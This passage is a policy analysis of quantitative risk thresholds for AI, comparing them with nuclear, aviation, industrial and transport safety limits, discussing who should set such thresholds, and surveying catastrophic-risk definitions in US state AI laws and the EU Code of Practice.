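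Deaths are hard to predict because they depend on how much radioactive material escapes and where people are at the time. Regulators therefore also limit events that come earlier in an accident. The best known of these surrogates is core damage, for which Behrens and Özcan give a US limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that limit, a country with 100 reactors would have about a 1% chance of core damage each year. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, so regulators also limit large releases of radioactive material. Behrens and Özcan give a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, but *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a list of safety standards posted on an online forum, gives 1 in 100,000. The two sources may be using different definitions, since the NRC has used both "large release" and "large early release".

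Core damage stands in for deaths much as a capability threshold stands in for harm from AI. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use a limit on risk to decide which safety measures are adequate, and they cite US nuclear regulators as an unusual example of this practice. Core damage is a firmer proxy than a capability threshold because engineers can model the physical steps between a melting core and a radioactive release. Nobody has an equally reliable model of the steps between an AI system's score on a biology test and an epidemic.

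The nuclear figures also have gaps. The committee's 1980 report discussed the loss of farmland or an important aquifer as a possible measure of harm but proposed no limit on it. Partly because of sabotage and earthquakes, the committee also doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release.

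### The human driver as a benchmark

Driverless cars replace human drivers, whose road deaths are on record, so a regulator can require the cars to kill fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do. The French rule that a new transport system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones follows the same reasoning. When someone switches to a driverless car, the risk from their own driving disappears, so the comparison measures the actual change in danger.

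Whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres on average, and a driverless car causes 4. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If they cover a tenth of the distance and cause 23 deaths per billion kilometres, everyone else causes 3. The driverless car is then safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, rested one. Roads and weather matter too, because a car that operates only on motorways in good weather should have a lower death rate than people who drive in all conditions.

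A rate per kilometre also doesn't account for how far people travel. At 5 deaths per billion kilometres, 100 billion kilometres of human driving a year would kill 500 people. Suppose driverless cars cut the rate to 4, but their convenience raised the distance travelled to 150 billion kilometres. They would kill 600 people a year, 20% more, even though each kilometre would be 20% safer.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold for AI. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human mistakes, and that misleading comparisons with human drivers have been used to excuse unreliable automated ones. Comparing deaths is still reasonable, because a death is just as bad whichever kind of mistake causes it. But the difference in how AI fails shows why an average can mislead. A faulty software update might cause a million cars to make the same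 mistake on the same morning, which is unlikely to happen with a million human drivers.

Numerical standards exist for parts of a car. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the international standard ISO 26262 allows random hardware faults to disable the brakes on all wheels at most once in 100 million hours, and sets a ten times looser limit for cruise control. The brakes would meet that standard even if the car's software failed to recognise a pedestrian and never applied them.

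The human benchmark applies to an AI system that takes over a defined job, such as reading X-rays, if somebody has recorded how often people get that job wrong. It can't be used for loss of control over AI, because that danger exists only because of AI and there is no human error rate to compare it with.

### Objections to the unit

AI has no unit comparable to the flight-hour, which exposes a known number of people to roughly the same dangers each time. One query may be for a recipe and the next for help with a cyberattack, and an autonomous agent may work for days on a single instruction. Copying "1 in a billion" without settling the unit gives absurd results. The table shows this for a catastrophic failure, using the earlier volume of 100 million queries a day, spread over 1,000 deployments.

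| 1 in a billion per | Exposure in a year | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 36.5 billion queries | 36.5 |
| Hour of each deployment's operation | 8.76 million hours | about 0.009 |
| Year of each deployment's operation | 1,000 deployment-years | 0.000001 |

Depending on the unit, the same number permits a catastrophe every ten days or one every million years. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Vertical notes that statisticians can count accidents per flight, per departure or per hour. The problem only rules out copying the unit, because a regulator can still state the limit as an annual risk to a person or a population and let each developer convert it into whatever unit suits the product. The conversion may be very uncertain, but that uncertainty is in the risk estimate and doesn't make the limit meaningless.

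The risk from an AI system can also change during the year. A company may update a chatbot's model or connect it to new tools, or users may discover a dangerous use for an unchanged system. An aircraft's average risk per hour, by contrast, refers to a certified design that the airline operates and maintains by approved procedures.

Aircraft change too. Under the FAA's procedure, anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. Sometimes a statement that the analysis still applies is enough, but a major redesign may need a new plan for showing that the aircraft complies. After significant changes, nuclear operators in Britain must likewise update their safety cases, the documents in which they argue that a plant is safe.

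An AI regulator could apply the same principle by tying each assessment to a version of the system and requiring a new assessment when the model, its tools or its users change substantially. This would be more work than in aviation because AI systems change more often. But a limit such as 1 in 10,000 a year doesn't become too strict or too lax just because the system changes. The regulator can divide the annual limit into limits for shorter periods, like the monthly caps described earlier.

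### Objections to the number

The lack of an accident record looks like a more serious obstacle. The British regulators started from aviation's accident record, but AI has caused no series of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so their derivation can't be repeated for AI. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic from which to predict its failures.

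Regulators can still set a limit without such a record. The NRC's advisers proposed limits on severe reactor accidents when very few had happened, by comparing nuclear power with airliner crashes, coal pollution and other causes of death. A regulator could do the same for AI, because deaths from other causes are on record. The lack of data makes it much harder to show that a system meets a limit, especially a very low one, but it doesn't determine how low the limit should be.

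The acceptable probability does depend on the size of the worst outcome. An aircraft carries at most a few hundred people, so the death toll of a crash has a fairly clear upper limit. An engineered epidemic could kill millions, and some researchers fear that a loss of control over AI could kill everyone. If people tolerate a given probability of a plane crash, it doesn't follow that the same probability is tolerable for a disaster thousands of times larger.

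If a regulator cared only about expected deaths, an event that killed 200,000 people would have to be 1,000 times rarer than one that killed 200 to be equally acceptable. According to the NRC history, the agency's advisers proposed in 1980 to give extra weight to accidents that cause many early deaths at once, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If we apply the coefficient in the usual way, as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths, and the larger event would have to be nearly 4,000 times rarer than the smaller one. This adjustment may still be too small for human extinction, because it gives no weight to later generations.

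Aviation's number also excludes deliberate attacks, so a regulator that copied it for AI would have no figure for misuse. A hydraulic pump's failure rate doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to fail, but an attacker will try one request after another until an AI system's safeguards fail, and may then publish the request that worked. A failure rate of 1 in a billion for ordinary queries therefore means little when some users are looking for requests that get past the safeguards.

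That objection rules out using the aviation number as a limit on misuse, but it has less force against using it as a limit on accidents, such as a faulty AI controller shutting down a power grid. It also doesn't prevent a regulator from limiting a person's total risk of death from AI, including the risk from attacks. The regulator would then need to estimate how often attackers will succeed, and revise that estimate whenever attackers changed their methods.

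Finally, people who face the risks of AI may never have agreed to them. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the journey, but a person who stops using chatbots could still die in an epidemic that someone else used one to cause. This is a good reason not to apply a passenger limit to the general public.

Other industries already impose risks on people who didn't choose them, and regulators have responded with stricter limits. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, US rules for rocket launches allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most exposed worker, but only 1 in 1,000,000 for the most exposed member of the public. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where there are vulnerable people, such as in schools, hospitals and prisons. People who live near a reactor are a closer precedent for AI than airline passengers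 are, although they usually have a vote in the country that licensed it, while someone in Kenya has no vote on the rules for an AI company in California.

The lack of a common unit and the pace of change are reasons to convert the borrowed figures, and the missing accident record is a reason to derive a figure another way. The other three objections undermine particular numbers. Two of them, the scale of the worst outcome and the lack of consent, mean that an aviation limit would be too lax for a global catastrophe, so they are reasons for a company to accept less risk, not more.

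### The case for holding AI to existing limits

Khlaaf and West argue that AI should meet the safety thresholds that already apply to critical infrastructure and defence systems. They point out that the United States developed its methods of nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and did not use that race to justify abandoning safety limits. They think competition with China is no better a reason to do so today. In their view, AI companies are taking over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions, and are using speculative dangers to justify weaker standards for systems that could kill people now.

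The argument for applying existing limits to AI is strongest when AI becomes part of a system that already has one. If a chemical plant replaces a conventional safety controller with an AI model, the people living next door have no reason to accept a higher chance of an explosion. The company proposing the change should have to justify any departure from the existing limit on grounds other than the use of AI.

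In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) shows how to derive a limit for an AI component from an aviation safety limit. His example is a braking system that uses a neural network to spot "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. A missed alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for the signs, so the whole function may fail up to once in 1,000 flight-hours. Pai uses an analysis of possible causes to allot 4 failures in 10,000 flights to signs the network misses, then halves that to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight. He then works out how often the network may miss a sign in a single camera image, given that the system checks 12 images in a row before confirming a detection.

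The method works because the task is narrow. The network doesn't learn during use, so it always gives the same answer to the same image, and its failure rate depends on how often difficult images turn up. Engineers can describe the airports, signs and lighting that the camera will encounter, but nobody can describe the requests to a general-purpose chatbot in the same way. The limit in Pai's example is also a million times looser than the one for a catastrophic failure. His method shows that aviation's system of limits can accommodate machine learning, but it is not evidence that a neural network could meet the 1-in-a-billion standard.

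Applying all of aviation's rules to AI would be much stricter than applying only its numerical risk threshold. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including aviation, nuclear power and finance, and found that each combines estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain outcomes. In aviation, the guarantee is a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. If a hospital used three copies of one AI model to check each other's drug doses, their errors would not be independent, so under the FAA's approach they would count as a single failure. The hospital would need another safeguard, however low the model's measured error rate. Touzet and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to give because current AI models are opaque, and they call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove.

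A more modest argument is that existing safety limits at least cap the risk society could tolerate from AI. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects figures from many industries. US building standards, for example, allow about a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of sudden, widespread structural failure for a storage shed, but only 1 in 10 million for a hospital. The post argues that people who demand such safety from buildings should not accept far higher odds of human extinction. This argument doesn't depend on any single figure, but the author compiled the figures with help from a language model, so anyone planning to use one should check it against the original standard.

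The cap works only if both sides of the comparison use the same measure. The chance of extinction is better compared with an individual's risk of death than with the chance of a crash anywhere in a fleet, because the hypothetical fleet above could have a 26% annual chance of a crash and still meet aviation's limits. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. Under the British nuclear limit, an annual chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000 would therefore be unacceptable. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1% monthly cap on existential risk comes to about 11% a year, roughly 1,100 times that limit if the catastrophe is extinction.

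The British limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each plant. Few people live near dozens of reactors, so limiting the risk from one plant comes close to limiting a neighbour's total risk from nuclear accidents. With AI, everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk from every powerful model. To give people similar protection, the limit would have to cover all the models together, rather than allow a developer a separate 1 in 10,000 for each of its models.

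Even then, 1 in 10,000 is a maximum, not a recommended level. A limit on individual risk doesn't account for whether people die separately or all at once, so a regulator would also need a stricter limit on societal risk.

The best objection to the cap is that people accept higher risks when the benefits are large enough. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably choose an operation with a 1% chance of killing her. If an AI system added an extinction risk of 5 in 10,000 a year but removed a separate one of 10 in 10,000, everyone would be safer with it, even though its own risk would be five times the British limit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could avert. If that is correct, ordinary commercial benefits are a weak reason to exceed a limit that already applies to power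 stations, which are also valuable. A developer who disagrees would have to identify the greater danger and show that its system would reduce that danger.

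## Why the threshold is a value judgement that each jurisdiction makes

An engineer can estimate how much danger an AI system adds and how much it removes, but not how large a benefit would justify the danger that remains. The same problem arises with ordinary hazards. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, or 0.1 expected deaths a year in total. Engineers can derive those figures from accident records and physical models, and others can check them for mistakes.

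Now suppose two residents accept the figures, but one wants to close the plant and the other wants to keep it open. They may disagree about whether cheap fertiliser is worth one death a decade, or whether the nearest households should bear the danger while distant shareholders take the profit. They may also disagree about whether people who lived there before the plant opened ever consented to it, or whether one explosion that killed 50 people would be worse than 50 separate deaths. A better risk estimate wouldn't settle these disagreements, because neither resident is wrong about the probability or the harm. Whoever sets a threshold must also judge what risk people should have to accept.

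Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories surveyed safety limits around the world for the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). They also concluded that mathematical models can calculate a risk but cannot determine whether it is acceptable. They still had to recommend limits for carrying natural gas by rail, so they adapted an existing standard for gas facilities, partly because its figures fell in the middle of the range they had found.

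British gas safety shows how the distribution of a risk can matter more than its average. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, discusses the case in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year. That was below the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, but some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, because the low national average did not protect those tenants.

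A value judgement doesn't have to be arbitrary. A council that rejects a plant with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk but approves a road with a 1 in 10,000 risk should be able to explain the difference. Evidence can also change people's minds about the benefits, for example by showing that the fertiliser isn't needed. But evidence and consistency only narrow the choice of threshold, and the jurisdiction still has to make it.

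### Whether cost-benefit analysis can supply the number

An economist might object that cost-benefit analysis does yield a threshold. The regulator requires safeguards until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents, and the remaining risk is the acceptable level.

However, the result depends on values the analyst has to supply. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million today and would prevent ten deaths.

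| What the analyst assumes | Value of the deaths prevented | Is the safeguard worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Each death counts as $10 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Each death counts as $3 million | $30 million | No |
| $10 million each, but the deaths are 50 years away, discounted at 1% a year | $61 million | Yes |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | $23 million | No |
| $10 million each, deaths today, but only the four victims inside the country count | $40 million | No |

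The safeguard and the number of deaths are the same in every row, but the conclusion changes with the monetary value placed on a life, the weight given to future people and whose losses are counted.

Researchers can estimate the price of a life from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but those workers accepted the risk in return for their own wages. Their choices don't establish how much risk a company may impose on people who receive nothing. Richer people can also afford to pay more for safety, so using each group's own figure would put a lower price on poor people's lives. Using one figure for everyone avoids this, but choosing to do so is a value judgement about equality.

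HSE also objects that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, so large enough benefits would allow a company to expose a few people to almost certain death. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a Danish government review, leaves out cost-benefit analysis because comparisons between lives, the environment and the economy are so uncertain. Leaving it out goes too far, since any limit on a plant implies a comparison of this kind. Cost-benefit analysis can't determine which values a regulator should hold, but it is useful because it forces the regulator to state the values behind a threshold.

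### British bands and Dutch limits

The British nuclear limits on individual risk come from an approach that HSE first published in 1988 and later extended to all the workplace hazards it regulates. The approach sets an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for a broadly acceptable risk. HSE calls a risk between the upper and lower limits "tolerable" rather than acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk because they want the benefits and trust that someone is controlling the danger properly.

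A company in the tolerable band has the same duty to keep reducing risk as a nuclear operator, a standard known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose the chemical plant could halve its risk with a new valve that lasts 20 years, saving 0.05 lives a year, or one life in total. If the regulator valued a life at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £3 million. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to buy it, because it may refuse a safeguard only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. It is vague. If the valve cost £10 million, engineers and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the cost was grossly disproportionate.

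HSE considers risk estimates, but it also expects companies to follow established good practice as a minimum, whatever the calculated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if the machine runs for only a minute a day. This protects workers when a risk estimate is too optimistic, but it helps less with a new hazard that has no established good practice yet.

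The Netherlands relies more on fixed limits. Dutch law caps individual risk for people near a hazardous site at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and the Federal Railroad Administration's survey reports that companies had to calculate this risk for planning purposes with one prescribed software package. A plant that exposed its neighbours to an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 would break the Dutch limit but could operate in Britain if its owner had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

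The difference is smaller in practice than it looks from those numbers. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them. Also, a British company whose risk is just below 1 in 1,000,000 must still adopt any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, whereas a Dutch company at that level has already met the limit on individual risk.

Each approach would be hard to apply to AI for a different reason. A fixed limit works best when everyone calculates risk the same way, and AI has no equivalent of the prescribed Dutch software. ALARP can work with rougher estimates, but the regulator needs to know which safeguards are available and what they cost, and AI companies hold most of that information.

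Limits can also differ within one country. HSE advises against building new houses where the annual risk to a typical resident would exceed 1 in 100,000, but it may tolerate ten times that risk for people who already live near a plant. The limit is stricter for new houses because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing plant safer, not because their residents would face more danger.

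### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Both countries also limit societal risk. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill at least 50 people are expected there more than once in 5,000 years. It based this figure on the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after the operators had made improvements.

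The Dutch criterion for nuclear plants limits accidents that kill at least 10 × N people to 10^−5/N² a year. That is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for at least 100, and 1 in a billion for at least 1,000. The Dutch limit for other fixed sites is the same.

The table compares it with three others. The British row extends HSE's figure for 50 deaths by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer.

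| Highest permitted frequency per year | At least 10 deaths | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, major industrial site | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| US standard for liquefied gas facilities | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flanders, fixed sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, fixed sites | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

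The British figure for the acceptable annual frequency of an accident causing 1,000 deaths is 10,000 times the Dutch one. Across industries and jurisdictions, Koessler and colleagues report a range from 10^−6 to 10^−11, which they take from the Federal Railroad Administration's survey. Their upper end is for the transport of dangerous goods in Britain, but the survey's formula for that limit gives 10^−7, which would narrow the range from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 10,000.

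The limits vary partly because they differ in scope. The British transport limit covers a whole community near a road, railway or port, whereas the Swiss limit at the other end of the range can apply to 100 metres of road tunnel. A tunnel ten times as long would have ten times the allowance. Limits might also differ because of population density, or because a committee copied a figure from elsewhere without much thought. So although the variation shows that competent regulators who know the same engineering have not converged on one number, it doesn't by itself prove that thresholds are value judgements.

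### Aversion to large accidents

The British and Dutch figures diverge as accidents get larger because the Dutch limit falls faster. Under the Dutch limit, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. Engineers usually call the British pattern risk-neutral, because frequency multiplied by deaths stays the same. The Dutch product falls from 1 in 10,000 for an accident with 10 deaths to 1 in 1,000,000 for one with 1,000, so in effect each death in the larger accident counts 100 times as much.

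There are good reasons to give large accidents some extra weight. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town may overwhelm its hospitals, close its main employer and leave too few relatives to look after the orphans. But a death is just as bad for the victim and her family if nobody else dies that day. If a government gave each death in a large accident 100 times the weight, it could prevent one such death with money that would have prevented dozens in smaller accidents. It would be better to estimate a disaster's additional damage and count it directly. Human extinction is a special case because nobody would be left to rebuild.

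F–N limits also have drawbacks, as HSE and the safety consultancy Risktec both acknowledge, though Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* still finds them helpful when people use them in context. One technical flaw is that an F–N limit tests each size of accident separately and never adds them up. Applying the Dutch limit to two hypothetical plants shows this.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with at least 10 deaths | 2 in 10 million a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
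| Accidents with at least 100 deaths | 2 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Accidents with 1,000 deaths | none | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.00002 | 0.00011 |
| Verdict under the Dutch limit | fails | passes |

Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and is twice as frequent as the limit allows. Plant B can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, each exactly as frequent as the limit allows. Plant A fails and plant B passes, even though plant B's expected deaths are more than five times as high and its worst accident kills ten times as many people. Aversion to disaster doesn't explain this result, because plant B is still about 50% worse if we square the number of deaths in each accident, which gives large accidents far more weight.

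Some jurisdictions limit how many deaths an accident could cause, however unlikely the accident is. Hong Kong and Flanders set this limit at 1,000. The Federal Railroad Administration points out that it may be impossible to prove that a frequency is exactly zero. If applied literally to AI, such a limit would forbid any model that could conceivably help someone start a large epidemic, however small the probability.

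Extending the lines instead gives very different answers. For an event that killed a million people, the British line would permit 1 in 100 million a year and the Dutch line 1 in 1,000 trillion, which is 10 million times stricter. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so neither figure should serve as a limit for AI. But the comparison shows that when the possible death toll is very large, the permitted risk depends heavily on the degree of aversion.

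### Who should decide for AI

AI developers currently make this judgement by default. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk on society's behalf, whether or not it writes down a figure. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, and governments made a similar declaration. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, read that declaration as a sign that governments were willing to challenge limits that companies set for themselves.

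Developers know more than anyone else about their models, which is a good reason to ask them for estimates but not to let them choose the threshold. A company can know how often a safeguard fails without knowing how much danger a stranger should have to bear. The company also profits from the release, while the stranger may not.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Regulators can employ specialists, revise a limit when circumstances change and answer to an elected government. HSE also published a draft of its framework for comment, received more than 150 responses and revised the text. But a legislature may give a regulator only a vague instruction, such as "keep risk acceptable", which would leave the choice to people with even less of a mandate.

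In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues found this problem in the proposed EU AI Act, which spread decisions about acceptable risk among several actors, including companies that would mostly assess their own systems. They warn that such arrangements may lack democratic legitimacy. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann writes that the final law still leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out how much harm to people's rights is acceptable.

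A legislature has the clearest mandate, because voters can remove its members. But it is slow, and few members could say whether a particular failure rate is achievable. In the Canvey Island case, specialists estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it, ministers judged it, and HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion. For AI, a legislature could similarly set the highest acceptable annual risk of a mass-casualty event and leave the regulator to convert it into requirements for particular systems.

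Citizens' panels, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and make recommendations, could help with questions on which specialists have no special authority, such as how much extra weight to give a disaster. Companies would find it harder to lobby people whose names nobody knew in advance. But voters can't remove a panel that decides badly, so it should only advise. Raman and colleagues recommend deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. That can reveal objections, but someone still has to decide when the stakeholders disagree.

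Whoever sets the threshold should do so before anyone tests the system, so that the result can't influence the threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of operating conditions before engineers test and certify the system. Because the threshold is already public, anyone who repeats the test can confirm or refute the certificate.

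The proposal separates the value judgement from the engineering, but choosing the conditions also involves values. A system might meet its limit for adults and fail badly for children. If the authority defined the conditions to cover only adults, the certificate would be accurate, but a hospital that used the system on children would still endanger them. The authority therefore has to consider who will use the system, as well as the conditions in which the developer wants to test it.

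### People outside the jurisdiction

These arrangements give a say to people in one jurisdiction, but the harm may occur elsewhere. AI companies offer their services worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold may need to count harm anywhere in the world.

Suppose one country allows its AI companies a combined annual risk of 1 in 10,000 that they cause a global epidemic. A second country has no AI companies and would accept a risk of only 1 in 1,000,000, but its residents face a risk 100 times as high as their government would permit. Banning the companies' products in the second country would barely help, because an attacker could be in any country and the epidemic would still cross the border.

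The first country may reach its threshold honestly and still neglect everyone else. If it has 4% of the world's population and the epidemic would kill the same share of people everywhere, a cost-benefit analysis that counts only its own residents leaves out 96% of the deaths. For the same benefit, the country would accept a probability 25 times as high as if it counted everyone. The analysis also leaves out what foreigners gain from AI, such as new medicines. But nobody has asked foreigners whether they accept the danger, and their gains may not make up for it.

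A treaty body could represent people in both countries. Shipping offers a modest precedent, because a ship registered in one country can endanger people in another country's ports. The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, has published guidelines that give a maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public ashore, and a target of 1 in 100,000 for new ships. These figures are only examples, and the guidelines leave the choice of values open.

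Governments would find it harder to agree on AI. The countries with the leading companies would receive much of the profit from a lax threshold, and they could refuse to join a treaty that set a strict one. If every government had to consent, the most permissive country with a large AI industry could keep the shared limit close to its own national one. If a majority could bind the rest, countries with no AI industry could impose a strict limit while losing little themselves, and the countries that build the models might leave the treaty.

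## What AI laws and company frameworks specify

No treaty sets a maximum annual risk from AI. The nearest substitutes are national and state laws, voluntary standards, and AI companies' own policies. A complete limit on risk specifies a severity, a probability and a period. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, at most one accident in 5,000 years that kills 50 or more people, specifies all three. Several AI documents state a severity, but as of December 2026 none of the main ones states a maximum probability. Only one, a model bill from an advocacy group, counts harm over a fixed period.

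### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

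SB 53 defines the severity precisely but not the probability. It doesn't define "material", so one lawyer could take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 1,000,000. It also doesn't specify whether the chance is per year, per model or over the model's lifetime. HSE chose almost the same number of victims but attached a frequency to it.

The time periods in SB 53 are deadlines for reviewing and reporting, so a company could meet them all while the risk it reported kept rising. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

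Legislators changed the severity figure while drafting the law. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis describes a version that required more than 100 victims but had the same $1 billion property damage alternative. Halving the number of victims to 50 doubled the amount of property damage treated as equivalent to one victim, from $10 million to $20 million, whether or not anyone intended this.

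The developer decides which models are dangerous enough to need safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to comply with their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that legislators wanted to use the companies' expertise while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed company frameworks should be, so the state could encourage companies to publish the probability at which they consider a risk material.

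New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the Act in 2026, keeps California's figures of 50 victims and $1 billion, and its limit to a single incident. It gives no annual probability either. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter in one respect, because it prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That phrase sets no number, but it would have let a court rule that a risk was too high. The 2026 text has no such prohibition. New York can instead fine large developers that break their own frameworks, fail to report an incident or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

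Fining companies for breaking their own rules discourages them from writing precise ones. If a company promised to keep the annual risk of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, a prosecutor could use the company's own estimates to show that it had broken the promise. A promise to keep the risk "acceptable" would be much harder to enforce.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York but also requires an audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits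 begin a year later. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures, but has no standard for judging the remaining risk if neither the law nor the company has stated a maximum.

California and New York also exclude risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

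### Harm in one incident and harm over a year

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Victims could claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect. Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 53, the bill covers harm from a single event or accumulated over any 12 months.

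The table compares the two definitions for some hypothetical harms. Each row describes all the harm that one model causes in a year.

| Harm from one model in a year | Severe enough for SB 53? | Severe enough for the model bill? |
|---|---|---|
| One biological attack that kills 60 people | Yes | No |
| Six biological attacks that kill 20 people each | No | Yes |
| Bad medical advice that kills 100 people, one at a time | No | Yes |
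| One biological attack that kills 200 people | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 leaves out the six smaller attacks, even though together they kill twice as many people as the single attack in the first row. It also leaves out the medical advice for a second reason, because bad advice is not a kind of conduct it covers. To limit the total harm from AI, legislators would need to add up harm over a period, because a product that millions of people use can do great damage without ever causing a large accident.

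The bill's 12-month period determines which past harms add up to a catastrophe, but the bill sets no limit, annual or otherwise, on the chance that one will happen. A developer whose model had a 1 in 100 annual chance of causing a catastrophe would, on average, owe nothing in 99 years out of 100.

Strict liability therefore lets the developer decide what probability of harm to accept, by comparing the cost of safeguards with the damages it expects to pay. That works reasonably well for harms a company can afford. But suppose a company worth $100 billion might cause an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. It can't lose more than it is worth, so it has a financial reason to weigh only 1% of the harm. Liability therefore can't replace a limit on risk for the largest disasters.

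### Acceptance criteria in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't set a maximum for either. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it describes as significant effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

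The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to decide explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a company normally defines a series of measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, though it may add estimates of risk. It then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go on developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk.

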